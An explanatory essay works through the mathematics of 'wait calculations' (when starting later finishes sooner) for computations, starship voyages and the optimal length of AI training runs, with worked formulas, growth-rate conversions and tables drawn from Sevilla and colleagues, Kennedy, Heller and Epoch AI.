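# When waiting beats starting: optimal timing and length of AI training runs, and what it means for pauses and races

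## What is the choice between starting now and waiting?

A wait calculation is a way of choosing when to start a long project while the tools for it keep improving. Someone who starts today works with today's tools, but waiting for better ones may speed up the work enough to make up for the delay. People have made such calculations for starships and long scientific computations. The same reasoning applies to training large AI models, because computer chips and the methods for using them improve from year to year.

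Suppose a job would take ten years on a machine bought today, and the speed of machines on sale doubles every two years. The budget covers only one machine, so anyone who buys now must use it for the whole job.

| Wait before buying | Speed of the machine | Working time | Job ends in |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 10 years | year 10 |
| 2 years | 2 | 5 years | year 7 |
| 4 years | 4 | 2.5 years | year 6.5 |
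| 6 years | 8 | 1.25 years | year 7.25 |
| 8 years | 16 | 7.5 months | year 8.6 |
| 10 years | 32 | under 4 months | year 10.3 |

Starting at once is nearly the worst choice in the table. Someone who waits four years before starting finishes three and a half years earlier than someone who starts immediately. But waiting too long pushes the finish date back again, as the last rows show, and short jobs gain nothing from waiting. A two-year job delayed by two years ends in year 3 instead of year 2. A short formula gives the best start date for a job of any size.

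All of this assumes that the early starter is stuck with the old machine. If the early starter can instead swap machines every two years without losing any work, the first machine does a fifth of the job in two years, the second does another two fifths in the next two, and the third finishes the rest in one more year. The job ends in year 5, ahead of everyone in the table. A reader raised this objection in a comment on *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*, a One Useful Thing newsletter essay about everyday projects that use AI. The reader argued that a software project can adopt a new AI model the week it comes out, whereas a starship crew cannot fit an engine invented after departure.

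The computing version of the problem dates back to at least 1999, when Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues worked it out in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They took Moore's law to mean that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. A calculation that needs 40 months on a current machine would then finish at about the same time if the researcher waited two years, bought a new computer and ran the calculation on it for a little over a year.

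The idea appeared earlier in fiction. In Bernhard Kellermann's novel *The Tunnel* (1913), which Centauri Dreams' *A Radium Age Take on the ‘Wait Equation’* (2022) retells, crews spend 24 years digging a railway tunnel under the Atlantic, and by the time the trains run, people are flying across in less than a day. In A. E. van Vogt's story "Far Centaurus" (1944), a crew sleeps through a 500-year voyage to Alpha Centauri and finds the planets full of people who left much later in faster ships. Andrew Kennedy used the term "wait calculation" in the title of a 2006 paper on interstellar travel. He assumed that travel speeds grow by 1.4% a year and, as Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) reports, found that the earliest possible arrival at Barnard's Star, six light years away, was about 712 years off.

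### What goes into training an AI model

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, that a program uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A training run is one continuous computation that fits the parameters to data or tasks. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts text, and the computation adjusts the parameters to reduce the error in its predictions. Pretraining loss measures that error, so lower is better. In the later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the computation adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Pretraining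 loss does not measure these abilities.

Compute is the amount of calculation a training run uses. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in 2025, according to the international expert review summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*. Anthropic used less than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. The company has clarified that its figure includes reinforcement learning, as the forum user backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*.

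Developers split AI training runs across many chips. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, took 2.788 million chip-hours, according to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. That is about 318 years on a single chip, or about two months on two thousand chips working in parallel. Unlike the ten-year job, an AI training run therefore has no natural length, because a developer with more money can buy more chips and shorten it.

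The price of calculation therefore matters as much as the speed of any one chip. Price-performance is the computing speed a dollar of hardware buys. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), which poses the start-or-wait question for AI, puts it at roughly 63 billion operations per second per dollar in 2022 and assumes it doubles every 2.46 years.

Methods also improve. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, thanks to better model designs and training methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how a company might measure it. In 2025 the company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP. In 2026 it trains a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, using improved methods. It then works out that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26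 FLOP to match the new model. The new methods used about a third of that, so the year's algorithmic gain is roughly threefold.

Effective compute is raw compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. In Davidson's example, the company's raw compute tripled, but its effective compute, measured in 2025-style FLOP, grew tenfold, from 10^25 to 10^26. Some methods help more in large runs than in small ones. If the company used its 2026 methods at the 2025 scale, the gain from those methods would shrink to a factor of 2.5 in Davidson's made-up numbers.

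A training run can, in principle, benefit from much of the hardware progress made after it starts, because the developer can stop the run, save the parameters and other settings it needs, and resume on newer chips. Sevilla and colleagues, however, treat the training recipe as more or less fixed from the beginning. Under that assumption the developer, like van Vogt's crew, mostly can't use better methods that appear after it has started.

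### Turning a yearly factor into a growth rate

Reports of progress come in awkwardly different forms. One source gives a doubling time and another says "three times a year". To compare them, or add them together, it helps to turn each into a continuous growth rate, written g. Something that grows at rate g multiplies by e^(gt) in t years, where e is about 2.72. Two conversions cover nearly every case:

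- from a yearly factor: g = ln(factor), so three times a year gives g = ln 3, or about 1.10
- from a doubling time in years: g = ln 2 ÷ doubling time, so 2.46 years gives 0.693 ÷ 2.46, or about 0.28

The e-folding time, 1/g, is the time the quantity takes to multiply by e, which is about 1.44 times the doubling time. Moore's law with an 18-month doubling time has an e-folding time of 26 months, or 2.17 years. This figure appears in *Simulations* (2012), a critique of scientific computing with a section on "when not to compute".

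The table below converts the rates mentioned so far and adds two that Epoch AI used in an analysis of training times: 1.35 times a year for price-performance and 3 times a year for algorithms.

| Rate as reported | Yearly factor | g | e-folding time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starship speed, up 1.4% a year (Kennedy) | 1.014 | 0.014 | 72 years |
| Chip price-performance, doubling every 2.46 years (Sevilla and colleagues) | 1.33 | 0.28 | 3.5 years |
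| Chip price-performance, 1.35 times a year (Epoch AI) | 1.35 | 0.30 | 3.3 years |
| Machines in the ten-year example, doubling every 2 years | 1.41 | 0.35 | 2.9 years |
| Moore's law, doubling every 18 months (Gottbrath and colleagues) | 1.59 | 0.46 | 26 months |
| Algorithms, 3 times a year (Epoch AI) | 3 | 1.10 | 10.9 months |

When two things improve together, their yearly factors multiply and their growth rates add. Based on Epoch AI's two figures, the effective compute that a dollar of hardware delivers grows about fourfold a year (3 × 1.35). The combined growth rate is 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40 per year, which gives an e-folding time of about 8.6 months. Kennedy's starship planners think in lifetimes because their e-folding time is 72 years, but an AI developer faces the same problem on a scale of months.

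The threefold figure for algorithms is toward the low end of current estimates. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates about sixfold a year, which would cut the e-folding time for algorithms alone to under seven months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure.

Using a single g also assumes that progress is steady, which it may not be. *Simulations* warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. Progress can also speed up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Loss is a different quantity from effective compute, so this does not mean that g rose sevenfold, but it is a good reason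 to be wary of any plan that needs last year's rate to hold for several more years.

### Three decisions that are easy to confuse

"Should we start or wait?" can refer to when to begin one training run, how long to let a run continue, or whether a whole field should hold back. An argument about one of these questions needs further support before it applies to the others.

A developer deciding when to start a training run can assume that chips and methods will improve on roughly the same schedule whatever that developer does, so the only problem is to time the start well. This is the case in the ten-year example.

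Deciding when to stop is different, because the developer has already committed to a set of methods and is watching the model improve. Another month of training improves it further but delays its release by a month. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* gives the impression that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late. They can make that comparison without forecasting next year's chips. If the finishing date is fixed, however, the start and the length become a single decision, because choosing one determines the other. Sevilla and colleagues set up their problem this way, which is probably one reason people conflate the two decisions.

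A field can hold back by pausing, which means temporarily halting some or all AI training, or by slowing down. The aim is usually not to finish sooner. Kaplan describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, under which developers would adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. The wait would therefore depend on progress in safety research, regardless of how cheap or fast chips had become.

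A single developer that waits has almost no effect on the world's rate of progress, g, but if every developer waits, g may change, because much of the progress comes from those same companies. A wait calculation takes g as given, so it cannot be used alone to predict the effect of a field-wide pause, which also depends on what activities the pause stops.

### Waiting is not the same as doing nothing

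The researcher at the beach loses nothing by being idle, because other people are building the faster computer. AI developers also get better hardware from chip makers, but a good share of the better methods comes from their own research, which would stop if they sent their researchers home.

At Epoch AI's rates, a developer that postpones its big run but keeps up with the best methods benefits from improvements in both hardware and methods, and the effective compute its money can buy grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) in about 8.6 months. If the developer instead stopped research and learned nothing from its rivals, it would benefit only from better hardware, and the same growth would take about 3.3 years. That is an extreme case, since some methods get published and staff change jobs. But a developer still gains much less from waiting if it does no research in the meantime.

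People who wait also miss what they would have learned by working, which the One Useful Thing essay calls the learning trap. Its author had spent years building teaching games by hand, and then found that AI could do much of the work from a written prompt. Waiting would have saved a great deal of effort, but without those years the author would not have known how to get an AI to build a game. AI developers can learn in a similar way from small experiments, which show them what to do in the large run while using a fraction of the compute.

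Buying chips during the wait is a less clear case. It keeps the project moving, but money spent on chips today gets today's price-performance and can't be spent on next year's chips. Epoch AI thinks developers can, with engineering effort, add newly bought chips to a run already under way. A developer could then spread out its purchases, but it would still have to decide whether to make each one now or later.

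The same distinction matters for a whole field. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to restrict the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable, while leaving them free to use the rest for work such as safety research. They treat work that needs little compute as negligible. Under such a rule, researchers could still think, write and run small tests, and the price-performance of chips would keep rising unless the rule also covered chip makers. Some inputs to the next large run would therefore keep improving while developers waited to start it. This is why people worry about an overhang, meaning capability that developers could reach quickly once the limits were lifted.

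## When does waiting finish a fixed task sooner?

Take a task that needs N years of work with today's tools, while the tools improve at a steady growth rate g. Someone who waits s years before starting has tools that are e^(gs) times faster, so the work takes N e^(-gs) years instead of N. Adding the wait gives the finishing date:

finish = s + N e^(-gs)

The first term grows with every year of waiting and the second shrinks. In the ten-year example, where g is about 0.35, waiting one month shortens the job by about 3.4 months, so it finishes about 2.4 months sooner. Each further month of waiting saves less, because the job is already shorter. Once the job would take only 1/g years, a short extra wait shortens it by as much as it delays the start, and waiting beyond that point makes the job finish later.

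Calculus gives the same answer. The slope of the finishing date is 1 - gN e^(-gs), which is zero when e^(gs) = gN. So:

- best wait: s = (1/g) ln(gN)
- working time after that wait: 1/g
- finish: (1/g)(1 + ln(gN))

For the ten-year job, 1/g is 2.9 years. The best wait is 3.6 years and the job ends just before the middle of year 7, so the four-year wait in the earlier table was almost ideal. If N is less than 1/g, the formula gives a negative wait, so the best time to start has already passed and the work should begin at once.

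A larger task calls for a longer wait, but the working time after the wait is always 1/g. Everything in the next table is in multiples of 1/g, so the table applies to any rate of progress.

| Task length with today's tools | Best wait | Finish | Time saved by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | none |
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 1.41 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.69 | 15% |
| 5 | 1.61 | 2.61 | 48% |
| 10 | 2.30 | 3.30 | 67% |
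| 100 | 4.61 | 5.61 | 94% |

Waiting saves very little time on tasks just over the threshold. Even a task twice as long as 1/g ends only 15% sooner, and a modest error in the forecast of g could eliminate that gain.

In the ten-year example, starting a year before or after the best date delays the finish by only about two months. With larger errors, starting too early is worse than starting too late. Starting three years early delays the finish by 2.3 years, compared with 1.1 years for starting three years late.

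### When a later starter overtakes

Someone who starts now finishes in year N. A rival who starts s years later finishes first if s + N e^(-gs) is less than N, which rearranges to:

N > s / (1 - e^(-gs))

For a rival who starts only slightly later, the right-hand side is close to 1/g, and it rises as s gets longer. A later starter therefore can't finish first on a task shorter than 1/g, but can on a longer one. If speed doubles every two years, a rival who starts two years later finishes first if the job is longer than four years, and a rival who starts eight years later finishes first if it is longer than about eight and a half. Someone who begins the ten-year job today will finish after anyone who begins it in the next nine and a half years, including people who start long after the date that would give the earliest finish.

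The physicist Robert Forward made this argument about starships, as Greg Matloff recalls in Centauri Dreams' *Incentive Trap 2 Minimizing the Wait Time* (2017). Forward said that if a ship leaves today on a thousand-year voyage, then a century from now somebody could fly the same mission in a hundred years. The second ship would arrive in year 200, eight centuries before the first. In this example, speed grows tenfold per century. At that rate, a ship leaving a century from now would overtake any ship that leaves today on a voyage longer than 111 years.

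No later starter can overtake a person who starts at the best date, because by then the task takes exactly 1/g, which does not meet the condition for overtaking.

### Computers and the 26-month threshold

Gottbrath and colleagues derived these results for computers in 1999. They used an 18-month doubling time, so 1/g is 26 months. Any calculation that would take less than 26 months on a machine bought today finishes earliest if it starts today.

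The paper's longer example is a job that needs 41.2 months on current hardware. The researchers take a year off, which the paper calls "slacking", then buy a new computer and run the calculation for 26 months. They finish in month 38, about three months sooner than if they had started at once. This 8% saving is in line with the small savings near the threshold in the table above. The paper also says, based on its graph, that a ten-month wait finishes a 40-month task five months early. Its own formula gives a saving of a little under three months, and no wait would save more than that.

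The paper suggests choosing problems that will take 26 months on the best machine the budget allows, because researchers should wait to start anything bigger and could already have started anything smaller.

At the rate of improvement Gottbrath and colleagues assume, a computation that takes less than 26 months finishes soonest if it starts immediately. In a comment on Centauri Dreams, a reader describes running a computation for a year in 1982 on a $100,000 machine. Decades later, the same job would have taken under two hours on a $400 home computer. The reader took this as encouragement to wait, but at the assumed rate, starting later would not have produced the answer sooner.

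### Kennedy's trip to Barnard's Star

For a voyage, N is the travel time with today's engines. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, worked through a trip to Barnard's Star, starting with a ship that travels at 150 kilometres per second and would take 12,000 years to arrive. That speed is roughly ten times as fast as the New Horizons probe would be going when it crossed Pluto's orbit.

Accounts of Kennedy's answer differ. He wrote that, with growth of 1.4% a year, the journey "can best be made in about 635 years from now" and would then take 145 years, for a total of about 780 years. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, gives the 712-year total mentioned earlier and treats the 1.4% as growth in speed.

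The formula explains most of this, because a trip that leaves at the best date lasts 1/g. If speed grew by 1.4% a year, the trip would take 72 years. A 145-year trip requires speed to grow by only about 0.7% a year, or one doubling per century, which is exactly what Kennedy assumes in a passage quoted by Centauri Dreams. The 1.4% must then be the growth rate of something that grows twice as fast as speed, most likely the economy or its energy supply. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so 1.4% more energy each year makes a ship of the same mass only about 0.7% faster.

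On this reading, the formula gives a wait of 636 years and a trip of 144 years, almost exactly Kennedy's figures. Together they make 780 years, which is a safer total than 712, because neither reading gives 712 for a 12,000-year trip. The e-folding time given earlier for his ships should also be about 145 years, not 72.

The result depends heavily on the growth rate. The table applies the formula to the same 12,000-year trip at three rates, the last from Heller's work.

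| Yearly growth in speed | Best wait | Trip | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (Kennedy's figures) | 636 years | 144 years | year 780 |
| 1.4% | 368 years | 72 years | year 440 |
| 4.72% (Heller) | 137 years | 22 years | year 159 |

The starting speed matters less. If today's engines could reach only 17 kilometres per second, the speed of the Voyager 1 probe, a trip starting today would take nearly nine times longer. At Kennedy's growth rate, that adds about 310 years to the best wait but doesn't change how long the trip takes afterwards.

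### Heller and the speed of light

Heller, an astrophysicist at the Max Planck Institute for Solar System Research, took the growth rate from historical records. He compared a steam locomotive of 1804, which moved at about one metre per second, with Voyager 1 in 2015. Speed doubled 14 times in those 211 years, or once every 15 years, which is a growth rate of 4.72% a year.

At this rate 1/g is 21.6 years, which Heller calls the "incentive travel time". If a probe launched now would reach a star in less time than that, a later probe won't get there sooner. If the trip would take 100 years with a launch now, waiting 33 years gives the earliest arrival, in year 55.

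He applied this to Breakthrough Starshot, a proposal to use lasers to push sails weighing about a gram to 20% of the speed of light. For Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light years away, he found that once probes can reach 19.6% of light speed, waiting for faster ones no longer means arriving sooner. That threshold is strikingly close to Starshot's target, but relativity has little effect on it. Covering 4.3 light years in 21.6 years takes 19.9% of light speed by simple division, and Heller's relativistic correction lowers that only to 19.6%.

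The speed-of-light limit matters more for distant stars. Suppose a probe can travel at 90% of light speed to a star 20 light years away. The trip will take 22.2 years. No probe can make it in under 20, so one that leaves more than 2.2 years later must arrive after the first. Speed can't double once it passes half the speed of light, and each extra unit of energy adds less speed. For a target ten light years away, Heller's best launch speed falls from 46% of light speed without relativity to 40% with it. Beyond 21.6 light years, the crew would have to wait for a ship faster than light under the simple formula.

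The same holds for any tool whose performance has a ceiling. As progress slows near the ceiling, 1/g gets longer, more tasks fall below the threshold, and the best start date moves earlier.

### Will the growth continue?

All of these dates depend on exponential growth continuing, in Kennedy's case for more than six centuries. Heller works out what would follow if the trend continued, but doesn't claim that it will. He also notes that small changes in the growth rate change the predictions dramatically. Doubling or halving the speed at either end of his record changes the doubling time by only about a year, but that tests the measurements and gives little evidence about the shape of the curve.

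The weak point is the shape of Heller's growth curve. As a reader of Centauri Dreams objected, his chart places Voyager 1's speed in 2015, although the probe left Earth in the 1970s. Moving that point to about 1980 makes growth faster until then, with speed doubling every 12 or 13 years, but leaves no growth for decades afterward. Centauri Dreams' *Holiday Reprise Voyager to a Star* (2024) notes that engineers still struggle to get any payload up to Voyager 1's speed.

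The Parker Solar Probe reached 191.2 kilometres per second in late 2024, according to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Flight* (2025), against 70 for the Helios probes of the 1970s. It got that speed by falling towards the Sun and would lose most of it on the way back out, so the increase is not evidence of better engines for leaving the solar system.

The start of the record is also doubtful. Another Centauri Dreams reader pointed out that galloping horses and sailing ships were faster than the first steam locomotive, so the curve before 1800 was much flatter than the chart suggests. The reader saw transport history as a series of S-shaped curves, one for each technology, with chemical rockets now near the top of theirs. This seems a better description than steady growth of 4.72%. Heller also says that speeds jump when new technologies arrive, and Starshot would be a very large jump. His trend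 line doesn't reach 20% of light speed until 2191, about 150 years after Starshot's planned launch.

Computing has a much better record of steady improvement than spaceflight, but exponential improvement is still an assumption in both fields. Berleant, Kodali and colleagues (2021) describe it as an often-observed pattern and name Wright's law as the main alternative. Under Wright's law, a technology improves with cumulative production rather than with time, so progress depends on somebody producing it.

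If machines stop improving and the owner of the ten-year job still waits the full 3.6 years, the job ends in year 13.6 rather than year 10. It would be safer to keep checking how long the job would take with the tools now on sale, and to start once that time is no longer than 1/g, where g is the current rate of progress. This check is hard when progress comes in jumps, because a quiet spell before the next jump looks the same as the end of progress.

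### Would people wait for ever?

Kennedy argued that the wait for a faster ship has an end, even if a faster one is always on the way. He called the apparent reason never to leave the incentive trap. A later ship can overtake one that leaves before the best date. Ships that leave from that date on arrive in the order they left, so fear of being overtaken is no longer a reason to stay at home. His abstract calls it "irrational" to wait because of that fear, partly because leaving earlier may turn out to be better if growth rates change.

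One reader compared the argument to Columbus staying in port because someone would eventually invent jet airliners. Kennedy replied in the same discussion that this missed the point, because the calculation gives a date to leave. Groups racing to settle the same world would need to know that date, since a group that leaves at the wrong time could arrive last. Kennedy's later paper, *The Wait Calculation* (2013), treats the departure date as a significant risk for colonists.

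The hope of a breakthrough that would beat the trend is a harder case. Kennedy thought a single discovery was unlikely to change the overall growth rate, which he saw as the sum of many sectors, and he argued that growth is hard to stop. Centauri Dreams' *Growing Our Way to Centauri* (2006) recounts his example of the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third of Europe's people. The population took until 1600 to recover, yet within about 150 years Europeans had better ships, reached America and developed credit-based banking. The blog's author, who trained as a medievalist, found this optimism hard to accept. Even if Kennedy is right about economies, spacecraft speeds may not grow with them. The world economy has grown several times over since the 1970s, but probes leaving the solar system have not become faster.

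Waiting for a breakthrough also delays arrival less than Kennedy's reply suggests, because the arrival date changes little when the departure is near the best date. Suppose his travellers reach their best departure date, when the trip takes 144 years, and decide to wait another 50 years. With only ordinary growth, the trip shortens to 102 years and they arrive about 8 years later than if they had left at once. If a breakthrough brings ships close to light speed, they arrive 88 years earlier. Waiting therefore makes the average arrival date earlier if the chance of the breakthrough is above about 8%.

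Each further 50-year wait without a breakthrough would delay the arrival by more than the last. The second would add another 20 years, and the third about 29. Each extra wait needs higher odds of a breakthrough to justify it, so even travellers who hope for one have to leave eventually.

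## How long should a training run last if it must end by a deadline?

A starship has a fixed distance to cover, but an AI training run has no natural size. More compute generally makes a better model, so a developer may choose a release date and then try to fit in as much training as possible before it. Sevilla and colleagues solve this version of the problem. In their basic case, a developer has a fixed sum of money, spends all of it on chips on the start date S, and runs those chips until the deadline T. The work done per dollar is:

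work = H(S) × (T - S)

H(S) is the price-performance of chips on the start date. It grows at rate g, so a later start means faster chips but less time to use them.

At the 2022 rate for chips, g = 0.281 per year, price-performance improves by about 2.3% a month. Delaying the start of a five-year run by a month loses only 1.7% of the running time, so the better chips more than make up for it. In a two-year run, the same delay loses 4.2% of the time, which is more than the better chips recover. The gain and loss balance when a month is 2.3% of the run, at a length of about 43 months. In general, the derivative of the work with respect to the start date S is H(S)[g(T - S) - 1], where T is the deadline. It is zero when the run length, T - S, equals 1/g.

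The best run therefore lasts one e-folding time, however far away the deadline is. A developer with a deadline ten years away should wait almost six and a half years, then train until the deadline.

Sevilla and colleagues illustrate this with a $1 billion budget and a 2030 deadline. The totals below come from their formula and their 2022 price-performance figure, and assume the chips run at full speed throughout.

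| Start | Length of run | Total FLOP | Share of the best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8 years | 1.6 × 10^28 | 65% |
| 2024 | 6 years | 2.1 × 10^28 | 85% |
| mid-2026 | 3.6 years | 2.5 × 10^28 | 100% |
| 2028 | 2 years | 2.1 × 10^28 | 87% |
| 2029 | 1 year | 1.4 × 10^28 | 58% |
| mid-2029 | 6 months | 0.8 × 10^28 | 33% |

### Why a fixed task gives the same length

The owner of the ten-year job had a different goal, to finish a fixed amount of work as early as possible, but the best working time was also 1/g.

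If the same owner instead has that earliest finishing date as a deadline and wants to do as much work as possible by then, the best run is the same one. If a different start date allowed more work by the deadline, a run starting then would complete the original job before the deadline, so the deadline would not be the earliest possible finishing date.

A bigger job calls for a longer wait when the task is fixed, but when the deadline is fixed, the best start date is always 1/g before it. A later deadline then allows more work without changing the length of the run.

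### Better methods and bigger budgets

Waiting gives a developer better methods as well as cheaper chips. It can also bring a larger budget, because companies have been spending more on training each year. Sevilla and colleagues used data available in 2022 to estimate how fast methods improve and spending grows.

The estimate for algorithms comes from a study of image-recognition models. The compute needed for a given level of performance fell 44-fold in seven years, so algorithmic efficiency grew at a continuous rate of 0.541 a year. The estimate for budgets starts from the compute used in large training runs, which had been doubling every 6.3 months, a rate of about 1.31. Cheaper chips explained 0.281 of this. The remaining 1.03 came from spending, which means budgets were growing about 2.8-fold a year.

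If the start date fixes the chips, methods and budget for the whole run, the best length is one divided by the sum of their growth rates.

| What improves while the developer waits | Combined growth rate | Best length of run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.281 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 0.822 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

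The best-known claim in Sevilla and colleagues' report, that large training runs will probably last less than 14 to 15 months, comes from the second row. They originally calculated about two and a half months for the last row. They corrected this in 2023, but the old figure is still in the report's conclusion.

They considered the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain input, and suspected that some language-model methods were improving faster than the image-recognition data implied. With Epoch AI's later estimates, the 1.2 years falls to 8.6 months.

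Sevilla and colleagues argue that the best length matters even though developers often have no fixed deadline and will wait longer for a better model. Many developers start runs at different times, so the most compute-intensive model released in any given quarter will come from the developer whose run was closest to the best length. This assumes that their budgets are similar, because a richer developer can release the most compute-intensive model even if its run was badly timed.

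### Adding chips during the run

The 9.1-month answer assumes that a developer trains to the end on the chips it could afford on the first day. If it starts early, it can't spend money that arrives later on that run. If it can add chips during the run, it can spend that money too.

A dollar spent on chips on a given date buys H(date) × (time left) of work, which is greatest 3.6 years before the deadline. The developer should hold any dollar that arrives earlier until that date, and spend any dollar that arrives later at once, because the work it can buy only falls from then on. This is true however fast the budget grows. The run starts when the developer spends the first dollar, so the best length is again 3.6 years.

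Sevilla and colleagues call this "hardware swapping", although in their equation the old chips keep working alongside the new ones. With a fixed budget, the option has no value, because the best date to spend is the same for every dollar. The person who changed machines every two years finished the ten-year job in year 5 only because they paid for three machines.

Better algorithms bring back a reason to wait. If the developer fixes its training recipe at the start, a later start gives a better recipe to every calculation in the run, including those on chips it has not yet bought. Sevilla and colleagues added this case in May 2026, crediting Sebastian DeLorenzo with developing it. Write g_H for the growth rate of chip price-performance, g_S for algorithms and g_I for budgets. The best length L then satisfies:

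(1 + g_S / (g_I + g_H)) × g_H L + (g_S g_I / (g_I + g_H)²) × (e^((g_I + g_H)L) - 1) = 1

No algebra will isolate L, but trial and error finds it quickly. With the 2022 rates, the equation becomes:

0.397 L + 0.324 (e^(1.311 L) - 1) = 1

At L = 0.85 years, the first term is 0.337 and the second is 0.664, which sum to just over 1. The solution is 0.849 years, or 10.2 months, as Sevilla and colleagues report. The equation also correctly reduces to 1/g_H without algorithmic progress and to 1/(g_H + g_S), the 1.2 years in the table, without budget growth.

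Growing budgets therefore shorten the best run from 14.6 months to 10.2, even when the developer can add chips along the way. In a 10.2-month run, about 40% of the computation takes place on chips bought after the start. Starting slightly later doesn't delay those purchases, and it lets the new chips run better algorithms. Epoch AI's 8.6-month estimate accounts for chips and algorithms but not budgets, partly because Epoch thinks developers can add chips during a run. By this equation, leaving out budgets makes the limit somewhat too long.

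The best length for a run depends heavily on how much of the recipe is actually fixed. If a developer could adopt every new method on the day it appeared, so that each day's calculation had that day's efficiency, the best run would last about two years at the same 2022 rates.

### How much does the exact length matter?

A run that starts L years before the deadline uses chips and methods e^(-gL) times as good as those on sale at the deadline, and uses them for L years. Dividing this by the result of the best run gives:

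share of the best result = gL e^(1 - gL)

A run twice as long as the best length achieves 74% of the best result, and a run half as long achieves 82%. Any length between about 0.6 and 1.5 times the best achieves at least 90%. If the best length is 14.6 months, that range is 9 to 22 months. Length matters even less in the case with added chips and a fixed recipe, where the best length is 10.2 months. Doubling that length achieves 78% of the best result, and halving it achieves 84%.

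A developer that trains for 29 months instead of the best length, 14.6 months, loses a quarter of its effective compute and ends up with a result it could have had about four and a half months earlier. With 36% more money, it could still match a rival that trained for the best length. If it trained for four times the best length, it would need about five times the rival's money. The argument that later starters will beat overlong runs is therefore strong for runs of four or five years, but weak for a run of 18 months.

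With a deadline, starting too late does more harm than starting too early by the same amount. If the best length is again 14.6 months, starting six months early achieves 94% of the best result, while starting six months late achieves 89%. The reverse was true for a fixed task, where a late start pushes back the finish by at most the length of the delay. A developer with a deadline who starts late enough gets almost nothing done.

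### Renting chips

In this model, a buyer pays the full price of a chip but gets no value from it after the deadline, so starting late wastes money. A renter pays only for the hours used. If rents fall and methods improve, an hour of computing is always better value later, so the renter should wait until just before the deadline and then rent as many chips as possible.

Sevilla and colleagues accept that their model doesn't apply to renters who need only a small part of the available capacity. Those renters have a strong incentive to wait and then train briefly on many more chips. The authors did not study this case in depth because they were mainly interested in the largest runs.

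DeepSeek-V3's final training run took about two months on two thousand chips. Finishing it in a day would require 116,000 chips, assuming no loss of efficiency from running that many together.

Compressing a run into the last moment before the deadline brings a modest gain. At the 2022 rates of progress in chips and algorithms, a renter who compressed a two-month run this way would get about 12% more effective compute for the same money. For a six-month run, the gain would be about 40%. Any efficiency lost by using so many chips at once would reduce these gains.

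Rents also don't fall steadily. The H100, an AI chip from Nvidia's older Hopper generation, cost $1.70 an hour on a one-year contract in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Someone who waited those five months got 28% less computing for the same money. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive Colette Kress said customers were renewing long Hopper leases at up to twice the original price, as Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026) reports. Yet The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden glut at around the same time. Prices swing so much that a renter could easily lose more on price than it gained from a well-timed start.

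A large developer may not be able to rent chips for a short period. SemiAnalysis found that on-demand chips had sold out in early 2026, and that AI labs were mostly taking contracts of four or five years, often for tens of thousands of chips. A developer with such a contract pays for its chips whether or not it trains on them. It will use the same chips for several runs, so delaying one run gives it better algorithms but not better chips. If the formula includes only the 2022 rate of algorithmic progress, the best run length is 1/0.541 years, or about 22 months.

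### What limits a short run on many chips

A training run adjusts a model's parameters in a long sequence of steps, each based on one batch of text. Every step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so the steps can't run at the same time. Extra chips mostly help by processing a larger batch in each step, which reduces the number of steps needed.

This works only up to a point, which researchers call the critical batch size. Beyond it, a larger batch improves each adjustment too little to justify the additional text. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured this point in two openly published language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They took copies of each model saved at different stages of training, trained them a little further with various batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that left the pretraining loss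 roughly as low as smaller batches did.

In both models, the critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and then levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A developer therefore can't use a huge number of chips well at the beginning of a run, and gains little from adding more once the critical size has levelled off. Merrill and colleagues used this pattern to retrain the smaller model, starting with small batches and doubling the batch size twice during training. The new run needed 43% fewer steps and ended with a slightly lower loss.

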